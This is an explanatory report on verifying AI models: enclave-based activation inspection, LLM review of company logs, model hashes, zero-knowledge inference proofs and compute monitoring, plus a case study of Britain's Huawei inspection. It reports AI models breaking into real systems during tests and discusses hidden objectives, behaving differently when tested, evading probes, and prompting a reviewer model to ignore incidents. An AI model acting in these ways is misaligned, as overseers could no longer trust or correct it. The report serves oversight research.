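Encryption slowed this inspection by about a third, several times the slowdown in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute the extra slowdown to how an AI chip gets its instructions. The computer's main processor has to send the chip the operations to perform, and processing a single word fragment takes hundreds of them. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with one instruction.

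The inspection tool, vllm-lens, can't work with a replay. It attaches small pieces of code, called hooks, that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and a replay skips this code. So vllm-lens turns the recording off, and the processor goes back to sending the operations one at a time. This creates far more traffic between the processor and the chip, and in an enclave, encryption slows that traffic down.

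McCann-Sayles and Verma timed each set-up with and without encryption, using a model they do not name:

| Set-up | Without encryption | With encryption | Slowdown from encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no inspection | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no inspection | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, vllm-lens reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

With the recording off, encryption costs about a third even when nobody is inspecting anything, so the hooks themselves add only a few points.

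These percentages understate how much inspecting a model slows it down, because they compare one slow run with another. Turning off the recording makes even an unencrypted run about 3.5 times as long. An encrypted run with vllm-lens took nearly five times as long as an ordinary run (2.168 seconds against 0.445). At that rate, a one-day test would take almost five days, so testers with less than a week before a launch would have to choose carefully which runs to inspect. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest changing the tool so that only the layers under inspection run the slow way, but nobody had done so at the time of the trial.

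The developer also needs protection from the inspector. If a model has 80 layers and each produces 6,000 activations per word fragment, a 1,000-fragment answer generates 480 million activations. A large collection of these might help a competitor work out how the model is built. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. It could, for example, release a probe's score for each answer and keep the activations inside. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar system and concludes that the encrypted hardware is ready for use. The part that would show testers useful signals without revealing the weights still has to be built and tested.

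In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu wrote that enclaves could not run models of 405 billion parameters or more without a prohibitive loss of speed. But within weeks, McCann-Sayles and Verma reported that the trial had run GLM-5.1, a much larger model, with its activations exposed. The harder methods on Seth and Sankarapu's list remain untested at that size. These include full activation patching and comparing a model with its version from before safety training, which a developer might be even less willing to share.

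But the trial didn't need the developer's permission, because GLM-5.1's weights were public. A developer that let outsiders read the activations of a model with secret weights would take a greater risk than Google did in Singapore's test, which concerned only the model's answers. The European Commission may be the first verifier able to insist on such access, because it can legally demand a model's weights.

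### A language model that reads the company's files

Activations can't show whether a company monitored its agents or reported its incidents. Its records might, but they are full of trade secrets and customers' data. One proposal is to let a language model read the records inside an enclave and release only a short verdict.

Suppose Australia wanted to know each week whether any of OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government system without permission. The two sides would agree on which logs to include, which open-weight model would read them, the exact instructions it would get and the form of the answer. Both would sign this plan, and the enclave would run nothing else. OpenAI would load its encrypted logs, the model would search them, and a simple program that both sides had read would release a yes or a no. One such answer a week can't reveal much about how OpenAI builds its models,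 even if the reviewing model makes a mistake. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so a working system of this kind could have alerted the government many weeks earlier.

Anthropic has already used a language model to search its own records, though it did not use an enclave and no outside party was involved in the plan. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as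 serious.

A language model can review far more transcripts than human auditors could read, but a yes-or-no verdict on that many could easily be useless. If the model wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, it would raise about 920 false alarms from 9.2 million, and the answer would be "yes" every week. The plan could instead require a count of flagged transcripts, or limit the verdict to the most serious cases. It could also let the company appeal by giving the enclave more context, such as evidence that a government server in a transcript was simulated.

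Missed incidents are harder to notice. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in AISI's own transcripts and checked the model against examples that staff had found by hand, but still treated the totals as lower bounds. A verifier could test the reviewer by adding 100 invented incidents to the records. If the reviewer found them all, its miss rate for incidents of that kind would be below about 3% by the rule of three, but real incidents may be subtler.

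A dishonest company could also try to fool the open-weight model that reviews its logs. It could experiment on its own copy until it found a phrase that made the model ignore an incident, then put that phrase in its logs. To make this harder, the plan could name five models and have the enclave pick one at random for each review. A phrase that worked on two of the five would then fail 60% of the time.

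A company could more easily leave records out than disguise them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that a company commit to its records in advance and that the verifier later demand a random sample to examine in a secure environment. If the company has published a hash of each log, it can't rewrite a log afterwards without detection. But it could still fail to log something, or send a risky project's logs elsewhere. Anthropic found its missing transcripts while preparing material for an outside auditor, not through the automated search. Human auditors would have to return regularly to check that every system's records still reached the review, and to think of questions the plan didn't include.

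The enclave could also fail. ANSSI noted in October 2025 that the technology lacked security certifications. A break-in would matter more here than in Singapore's test because the enclave would hold a company's internal records instead of a set of questions.

A public demonstration of such a reviewer already exists, but it is unsafe for real files because anyone can sign in as both parties. As with enclave tests of models, the slow part of a real system would probably be reaching agreement, and instructions in ordinary language are more open to dispute than code. For example, the two sides' lawyers could argue for some time over what "without permission" means.

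### Are the methods too immature for law?

Many researchers doubt that interpretability can support legal decisions. Models appear to store more concepts than they have separate places for (superposition), so the patterns for different concepts overlap. A probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating the overlapping concepts, did worse than simple probes, and one in which steering proved fragile.

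An auditor with access to a model's internals can evidently still miss a serious problem. After the four break-ins, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. One of the four involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a model on which the company has used steering.

If a law rewarded good probe results, developers would also have a reason to train models to produce them. A model trained this way might keep its hidden objective but represent it in a way the probe didn't detect.

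Seth and Sankarapu accept much of this, which is why they want a voluntary pilot before any legal requirement. A developer would support one claim with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Faking all three would be harder than faking one. An outside verifier would set minimum standards in advance, repeat the work in an enclave within a fixed budget, such as one day on an H100, and publish the outcome, good or bad.

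However, the pilot covers only claims that a verifier can mark right or wrong on a set of unseen examples, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It wouldn't test the claims that motivate the paper, because a verifier can't mark a claim like "This model has no hidden objective" in this way. The official's 10% estimate might therefore barely change even if a developer passed the pilot.

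Methods for inspecting a model's internals are immature, which is a good reason not to certify a model as safe on their evidence, but a much weaker reason to ignore that evidence when it contradicts a developer. Suppose a developer claims that its model behaves the same whether or not it classifies its situation as a test. A verifier suppresses the internal signal for "this is a test", and the model's rate of misconduct doubles. The developer might reply that the steering damaged the model. The verifier could check this by subtracting random lists of numbers of the same size instead and seeing whether misconduct rises as much. If it doesn't, the result is strong evidence against the developer's claim, even if nobody fully understands how the model represents a test.

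A regulator could use a probe's alarm similarly, as grounds for reading the flagged transcripts and demanding an explanation. It shouldn't impose a fine based on an alarm alone, because many alarms may be false.

A search that finds no hidden objective is only as reassuring as the searcher's chance of finding one. Nobody has measured that chance for objectives that arose by accident in commercial models, because nobody knows which models have them. Researchers can measure it for objectives they plant themselves. Any state that can rent eight H200s could run this test with GLM-5.1 and vllm-lens, comparing auditors who see the model's activations with auditors who see only its answers. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, such internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling safe models from ones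 that only seem safe.

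## Proving which model produced an answer

An auditor who examines a model's activations learns about one set of weights. The findings are useful to a hospital only if its answers come from the same weights, and providers have reasons to substitute something else. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several substitutions that save money, including a smaller model at busy times, a less precise version of the advertised model, and a stored answer to a similar question. If a provider does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the text they receive.

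In August 2026 a founder of Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, which was set up in 2023, proposed that developers publish a hash of every model they deploy, record their safety tests inside an enclave, and put a copy of each model in escrow, so that outsiders could check the hash and the tests later. The founder compared this to commercial operating systems. Their makers keep control of the code, but each component has a hash, so two customers can confirm that they have the same version. An AI model has only a name, and the model behind the name "Model 4.5" may change from one day to the next. British inspectors of Huawei's telecoms equipment had a related problem, because they couldn't match the source code to the shipped product.

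### A hash for every deployed model

The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, and a verifier may want to check one part without reading all of it. Tinfoil (2026), the company whose enclave ran GLM-5.1, describes a method for this called a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The developer cuts the file into blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes those hashes in pairs and repeats the process until only one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any number in the file changes the root. To check one block, a computer needs only the hashes along the path from that block to the root. A terabyte cut into one-megabyte blocks gives about a million blocks, or 2^20, so the path has 20 steps.

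Once a developer publishes the root, it can't later pass off a different file as the model it committed to, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Nobody can work backwards from the root to the weights either, so publishing the root reveals almost nothing about them.

Hashes would have helped Britain's institute in November 2026, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra some days before the launch. If OpenAI had supplied a hash of the test version's weights and published another at launch, the institute could have compared them. Different hashes would have shown that the weights had changed since the test.

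A list of hashes shows when a model changed but not by how much, because altering one number in a model changes its hash as completely as retraining does. A testing body would have to decide after each change whether its old results still applied. A hash also covers only what the developer put into it. Filters, hidden instructions and tools are separate from the weights, so a developer could remove a filter against biological weapons without changing the weights' hash. Song's design avoids some of this problem by also committing to the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words.

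More importantly, a hash alone doesn't prove which model produced an answer. A dishonest provider could publish the hash of the model that passed the tests and serve a different model.

### Recorded tests and a model in escrow

Under the second part of the proposal, the developer would run the tests for its safety report inside an enclave. The enclave would keep complete transcripts and sign them, along with hashes of the inputs. This would expose a developer that edited a bad answer, dropped the questions its model failed, or reported results from a different model.

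The recording would be complete only for runs inside the enclave, so a developer could try ten versions of a model elsewhere and record the test of only the best one. The developer would also choose the tests. Some evidence can't be produced inside an enclave at all, such as a trial in which beginners attempt laboratory work with a model's help.

Escrow means a third party holds something and releases it when agreed conditions are met. The founder suggested releasing a model once public models had overtaken it on every risk that developers track. For hacking, that might take less than a year, since Britain's institute found open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones. But if open models lagged further in even one area, perhaps biology, that could delay the release much longer.

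Once the weights were public, anyone could hash them, compare the result with the hash from launch day, and repeat the recorded tests. Researchers could also look for hidden objectives with methods that didn't exist when the model came out. Officials in Nairobi could save a few hundred answers from a public service today and check in 2028 whether the promised model had written them. For this check, the developer would also have to release the hidden instructions it gave the model and the random numbers used to choose words. A developer that expected such a check would have a reason not to swap models in the meantime.

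By then, any harm would already have happened. The escrowed copy would also be another target for thieves. The developer could encrypt it and divide the key among five trustees, any three of whom could open it together, but it would have to prove on the day of deposit that the encrypted file matched the published hash. Otherwise the trustees might open the file two years later and find the wrong model. Many developers would object to giving away even an old model, because competitors could learn from its design. Their home state could also forbid the release. The United States barred foreigners from even using two Anthropic models in June 2026, so it might well stop a company from publishing the weights of one.

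### What Anthropic has adopted

When the proposal appeared, frontier releases carried no such identity, according to its author. Anthropic had already promised something related to the first part, a prototype of "provable inference" that would sign a model's outputs in a way that ties them to one set of weights. (Inference is the running of a trained model to produce answers.) *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting that May on the assurance and verification of AI development, quotes the commitment.

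On 19 October Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that it had built the prototype. The prototype runs on the systems that serve real users and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the text that passes between its internal systems, which caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification" because the old name suggested only one of the several methods that could work.

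All this mainly protects Anthropic against an intruder or employee who tampers with its models. It doesn't let an outsider run the check. The roadmap mentions neither public hashes nor escrow, so Anthropic hasn't adopted the Taiwanese proposal, which came after its own commitment. A foreign government could ask the company what the prototype has found, but it couldn't verify the answer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

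A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider prove to an outsider that the weights committed to by a hash produce a certain output from a certain prompt, while revealing nothing else about the weights. The outsider wouldn't need to repeat the computation or have an AI chip.

A simpler trick shows why checking can take so much less work than computing. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider states that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*, and that each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. By the ordinary method, repeating the calculation would take 10,000³, or a trillion, multiplications of single numbers. The verifier can instead choose a random list of 10,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether

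*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This means multiplying a matrix by a list three times, which takes 3 × 10,000², or 300 million, multiplications. If even one entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near 2 billion, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most about one in 2 billion.

In this version the verifier still needs all three matrices, but full proof systems remove that need. Roughly, the provider commits to the weights and to the intermediate results of the computation. A series of random tests then reduces the computation to a small number of values, which the provider reveals together with their paths in a hash tree. Random masks keep these values from revealing the weights. The provider must derive the tests from a hash of its commitments, so it can't choose convenient ones and can make the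 proof without the verifier present.

Until recently this was far too slow for large models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) mentions an earlier system that took just under fifteen minutes to prove each answer from models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a free prototype that its staff built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model in the recent results. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token.

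According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, which is enough for roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 chip then proves about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. The proof is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. A previous system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

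At these speeds, a government could demand proofs for a whole test. Proving the answers to a thousand questions of 1,024 tokens each would take the provider about two and a half hours on one H100, and the government could check the proofs in under five hours on an ordinary server. But proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it, so no provider is likely to prove every answer it gives customers.

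FlashProve proves less than a reader might infer from its headline figures. Solberg points out that, by default, each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the text it has been given. That would be enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but against a looser standard. The system doesn't check whether the provider chose words using the random method it promised, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as a complete one.

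Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, covers a whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. On one chip, it proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. But the proof isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so he recommends the present version for open-weight models. A state could rerun those models itself, but a proof would still help a hospital that buys answers from a hosting company and has no suitable chips.

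Both systems also prove answers from a slightly different model than the one providers normally run. AI chips usually work with rounded decimal numbers, while the proofs require whole numbers and exact rules. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the two versions disagreed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A provider can either serve the whole-number version to everyone and accept some loss of quality, or keep serving the original and sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer.

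Song tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the ordinary computation, within a tolerance for rounding, but this gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315. So far Song has proved full answers only for much smaller models than Maverick.

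The software may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the security of FlashProve's protocol. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. A government that relied on the system would want its own experts to compare them.

### Running a sample of the answers again

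A verifier with a copy of the weights can skip the cryptography, run the same prompt again and compare the outputs. This takes no more computing time than the original answer, and often less, because the verifier already has the text and can process all its tokens at once instead of generating them one at a time.

But an honest provider's answer may not match the rerun exactly. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.00, because each sum is 1.004 and rounds down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. The order inside an AI chip can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the chip is processing in the same batch.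 In models like Llama 4 Maverick, which send each token to a few of many specialised parts, a tiny difference can also change which parts a token goes to.

Usually none of this affects the text. But when two words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ too.

One solution is to fix the order of the arithmetic and the random numbers so that every run gives identical results, though this may slow the service down. Another solution is to accept small differences. *TOPLOC* has the provider store a compact fingerprint of some of the model's activations. The verifier then runs the same prompt and answer through the model and checks whether the activations are close enough. In experiments, this method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, even when the provider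 and the verifier used different types of chip. The experiments tested only particular substitutions, and a provider that knew the tolerance might look for a change small enough to stay within it. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg presented another prototype that copes with varying outputs. He later worked on FlashProve.

A verifier can rerun a random sample of answers instead of all of them. The provider could log all its answers, publish the root of a hash tree over the log, and only then learn which 300 the verifier has picked. If 1% of the answers came from another model, this check would catch the substitution with a probability of about 95%, by the same calculation as for falsified log entries.

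A mismatch would still need a second check, because if the comparison wrongly rejects one genuine answer in a thousand, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Missing entries are more serious, because a provider could leave the swapped answers out of the log. If customers received a hash path with each answer, they could check that the answer was in the log, and one of them would soon notice if a provider omitted 1% of its answers.

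Whoever reruns the 300 answers needs the weights, the prompts, any hidden instructions and the random numbers. A government with a few rented chips can do this for an open-weight model. A closed developer is unlikely to send its weights to Nairobi, and its customers might not want officials to read their conversations. The rerun could instead take place in an enclave like the one in Singapore's test, or in a sealed room with no network connection, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes. The state then wouldn't hold the weights, but it would have to trust the enclave or whoever guarded the room.

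With zero-knowledge proofs, only the provider needs the weights. Proving the same 300 answers with FlashProve, at 1,024 tokens each, would take about 47 minutes on one H100, and checking the proofs would take about an hour and a half. Proving a few hundred answers this way seems the most practical use of zero-knowledge proofs for a distant state, although no developer has yet offered it for a closed commercial model.

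### Letting two computers argue

In refereed delegation, a verifier with very little computing power gives the same task to two rivals. If their answers agree, the verifier accepts the answer. If they disagree, it finds the first step where the rivals' computations differ and runs that step itself.

Suppose the task takes 2^30 steps, or about a billion. Each computer can produce a hash of its state (all the numbers in its memory) at any step.

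1. The verifier asks both for the hash at the halfway point.
2. If the hashes match, the two still agreed there, so the first difference comes in the second half. If they don't match, it comes in the first half.
3. The verifier repeats the question at the middle of that half, then at the middle of the remaining quarter, and so on.
4. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute. After ten rounds about a million are left, and after 30 rounds only one.
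5. The two computers supply the few numbers that go into this step, with hash-tree paths to show that they belong to the last state both agreed on. The verifier does the calculation and sees who was wrong.

The referee could run on a laptop. Most of the extra computation comes from running the full task a second time, since resolving a dispute takes only about 30 short exchanges. The arithmetic has to be identical on both machines, because otherwise rounding could make their results differ even if neither party cheated.

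The method works as long as one of the two computers is honest, and the verifier doesn't need to know in advance which one. If both agree on the same false answer, the verifier never finds out. Both computers also need the model's weights. For an open-weight model, Kenya could hire two competing cloud companies. For a closed model, a second computer owned by the same developer would not be a real rival. A cloud company that already hosts the model would be better, though it might not want to expose a supplier whose model brings it customers. Song concludes that this method doesn't suit a single closed provider that has to convince the public.

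The three methods differ mostly in who needs the weights:

| Method | Who needs the weights | Computing cost | How a false answer could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider | About 70 to 95 ordinary runs for the provider; under half a minute for the verifier | A flaw in the proof system or its software |
| Recomputing a sample | The provider and whoever reruns the answers | At most about one ordinary run per sampled answer | An incomplete log, or a change small enough to look like rounding |
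| Refereed delegation | The provider and a rival | Two ordinary runs, plus about 30 exchanges in a dispute | Collusion between the two |

### Claims about training and chips

Some claims concern how a developer made a model, such as how much compute it used or which data it left out. A proof of training would let a developer commit to its data and method and then show that the weights came from them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof covered a 512-token challenge and took from 15.7 seconds for the smallest model to 130.6 seconds for the largest.

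Frontier models learn from trillions of tokens. Proving 10 trillion tokens one 512-token piece at a time, at the speed for the largest model, would take about 80,000 years. A practical scheme would therefore have to prove a random sample of the training steps. Even a complete proof would cover only the run that the developer declared. It could show that a given model's training didn't include a set of virus genomes, but not that the developer had no second model trained on them.

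To look for undeclared work, a verifier has to monitor the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on the cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash and timestamp all traffic in both directions, and the operator would later have to show that its declared computing jobs account for that traffic. *A system overview* suggests that such records might help a verifier tell training from ordinary use and check that a data centre runs only approved models. It also suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might replace the reruns in sealed rooms if the proofs improve enough. The device can't detect chips in an undeclared building, and an operator might hide some data inside traffic that looks normal.

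Power sensors would give less detail. Training and answering questions draw electricity in different patterns, and researchers at the May workshop described early work on telling such workloads apart. A sensor can't identify the model or its data. *AViD Workshop 2026* counts this as a possible advantage between rival countries, because a sensor that measures so little is unlikely to leak trade secrets. Its readings are also harder to falsify than a report from the operator's own chips.

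At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined another idea, a test of a chip's memory. The inspector fills the memory with random data and then demands pieces of it back at short notice. If the chip returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Repeating the test at random times would make it difficult to use the chip for anything undeclared.

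A state such as Kenya can seldom use any of these devices. Somebody has to attach the tap to a cable in a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, check that nobody has bypassed it, and return if it stops working. Kenyan inspectors have no right to enter those buildings. The developer would have little reason to invite them, and even if it did, its government might refuse. The designs mostly assume an agreement between the states that have the chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes rules that the United States and China might negotiate, which depend on each side being able to verify them. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, an overview by David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who stresses not being an expert, judges that the tools aren't ready for use. On this view, a treaty signed today would probably have to shut data centres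 down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The centres could reopen once better tools were available.

A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre has more leverage, because it could make a tap or a power sensor a condition of the building permit or the electricity supply. This would cover only the work done there, and the company could train its riskiest models elsewhere. A state without a data centre could join a treaty and see the inspectors' findings, but it would have to rely on the inspectors. It can also buy satellite pictures, which show new buildings and cooling equipment but not what the chips are doing.

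Proofs of training are the exception, because anyone can check them remotely. If a developer published one, Kenya could verify it as well as the United States could. But Kenya couldn't force the developer to publish a proof, and it couldn't find out about training runs the developer left out.

### A valid proof of a poor test

Suppose a developer commits cryptographically to its model's weights, gives the model 500 requests for help with weapons, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof for each refusal. After checking every proof, the officials in Nairobi can be almost certain that these weights produced these refusals in response to these requests. They still don't know whether the requests were a good test. The developer may have written requests that were easy to refuse, or trained the model on them. All 500 may have been in English. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested,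 and the proofs would still be valid.

A proof covers only the questions that somebody chose to ask, and better cryptography won't change that, so it would be more useful to let the officials choose them. They could send the public service 50 requests of their own in Kiswahili and ask for proofs that the same committed weights produced the answers. Fifty refusals wouldn't establish that the model was safe, since by the rule of three it could still comply with up to about 6% of such requests. But a single harmful answer with a valid proof would refute a claim that the model always refuses, and the developer couldn't reply that another model had written it.

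## Britain's inspection of Huawei equipment, 2010 to 2020

British inspectors spent much of a decade trying to check that Huawei's telecoms equipment matched the version they had examined, long before anyone tried this with AI models. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied Britain's phone and broadband networks, and the government worried that China might use the equipment to spy on those networks or disrupt them. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Probably few governments have had such deep access to a foreign company's product for so long.

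### Who paid and who decided

Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the British government controlled most of what it did. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, approved the list of products to examine. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff. All permanent staff at the inspection centre needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and in 2017 the centre removed three recruits who had failed to get it.

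In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Its terms of reference appear in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. The NCSC, not the accountants, reviewed the technical work.

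The inspectors mostly found small faults, such as the low-impact problems in three 2019 reports that the centre sent to Huawei before the NCSC and the network operators. Normally, Huawei, the NCSC and the operators received the findings at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details while Britain protected its networks, as it did in 2019.

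At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, about as many as the European Commission's AI safety unit has now. The centre completed 39 product evaluations that year.

### Matching the code to the equipment

Network equipment does not run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates the code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people can hardly read. Huawei sent the source code to Banbury and the binaries to the network operators. To show that the two belonged together, the inspectors needed to:

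1. get the complete source code for one version of a product;
2. recreate the set-up in which Huawei had compiled it, with the same tools and settings;
3. compile the code themselves;
4. compare the result with the binary in British networks, and explain any differences.

If the two binaries are equivalent, the network runs the code that the inspectors read. The comparison also exposes missing code, because an incomplete copy won't produce the same binary.

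The centre first tried this in 2011 but failed at the first step, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

The inspectors then got stuck at the second and third steps, because Huawei itself couldn't reliably compile the same code into the same binary twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* gives the reasons. Huawei compiled its software on machines that still held code and files from earlier jobs. Some of its tools gave varying results or optimised the code differently depending on the machine's settings. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. The centre couldn't easily recreate many of these set-ups.

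Huawei and the centre chose four products for a trial. After considerable work on both sides, they rebuilt one, a piece of broadband equipment. But no British operator could install the rebuilt version, because it depended on other software versions that the operators didn't have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products by the end of 2018. It agreed with the NCSC that Huawei would do better to redesign its whole process for building software.

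In 2019 the centre matched eight product builds, which gave the NCSC confidence that inspectors had examined those particular products. But according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, Huawei had achieved the matches through a special project for Britain, not its normal process, so the NCSC doubted that they would last. The inspectors' workload was also growing, because in 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station and the centre had to analyse each one.

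### What the inspectors found

The inspectors could still learn a lot from code they couldn't match to the software operators were using. In 2018 they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. They also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station to see whether Huawei's promised improvements had worked. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption component, from four different releases. The newer one had only six full copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

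Under Huawei's own rules, programmers were supposed to avoid certain functions that copy data without checking that it fits, because attackers can exploit the overflow. In a part of the base station that handles outside traffic, about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions still used the unsafe kind. In some places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. The board suspected that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

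British officials also checked a claim about Huawei's conduct. Huawei had said in a 2013 publication that a central repository let it manage outside software components throughout their life. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, the company presented its process and some evidence that staff followed it. The NCSC then chose OpenSSL as an example and had specific searches run on Huawei's live development database. They showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws. The NCSC would probably not have learned this from documents that Huawei had selected.

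Huawei sometimes resisted the centre's findings. In 2016 it rejected a report criticising how it kept track of its code and tools, but later work showed that the problems affected all its product lines. In 2018 it accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The board called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

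The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but inspection could not prove this. A deliberate flaw can look just like a careless one, and the inspectors found hundreds of flaws a year.

### Limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report*, for 2014–15, concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board repeated this in its 2017 report. Yet the centre had failed in 2011 to match the code it inspected to the code running in the equipment, and it had still not managed to do so. The earlier assurance therefore rested partly on an assumption that the inspectors were reading the right code, which a minister who read only the conclusion could easily have missed.

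In 2018 the board said for the first time that it could offer only limited assurance. One reason was that the inspected code could not be linked to the equipment in use. Another was that Huawei used outside software that would soon lose support. The table shows how the work developed.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source code | The board's overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
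| 2017 | 27 | 1, not yet in use | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No more confirmed; operators couldn't use the first | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | Specific problems fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

An article in The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, argued that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the products in use. That is possible, but the code tested in Banbury probably had much in common with the code running in the networks. The centre's findings also led Huawei to fix flaws in British equipment. The NCSC offered limited assurance only because, thanks largely to the centre, it understood the defects fairly well and could direct repairs itself in an emergency. It took the number of problems found as a sign that the system was working.

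Throughout this period, Britain also used safeguards other than inspection. In January 2020 the NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep suppliers like Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit them to 35% of the rest of their 5G and full-fibre networks. It gave several reasons for treating Huawei as high-risk, including a 2017 Chinese law under which the Chinese government could order the company to harm Britain. Inspecting code could not have removed that risk. A government that can't fully check an AI model could similarly keep it away from power stations and limit how many hospitals depend on it.

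### How American sanctions changed the product

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, which restricted its access to American technology. Huawei responded by stockpiling parts and designing replacements. Most equipment was also exempt from the restrictions if no more than 25% of its content was American. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) looked at the first redesigned products and thought inspectors could manage the changes.

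In May 2020 the United States closed those gaps with a rule covering chips that Huawei had designed with American software or that its suppliers made with American equipment, however small the American share. The NCSC published an analysis explaining why it could no longer rely on its old arrangements.

The first problem was legal. The evaluation centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the American blacklist, so Huawei couldn't send it affected equipment, designs or binaries without an American licence. This in effect stopped Britain from inspecting that equipment.

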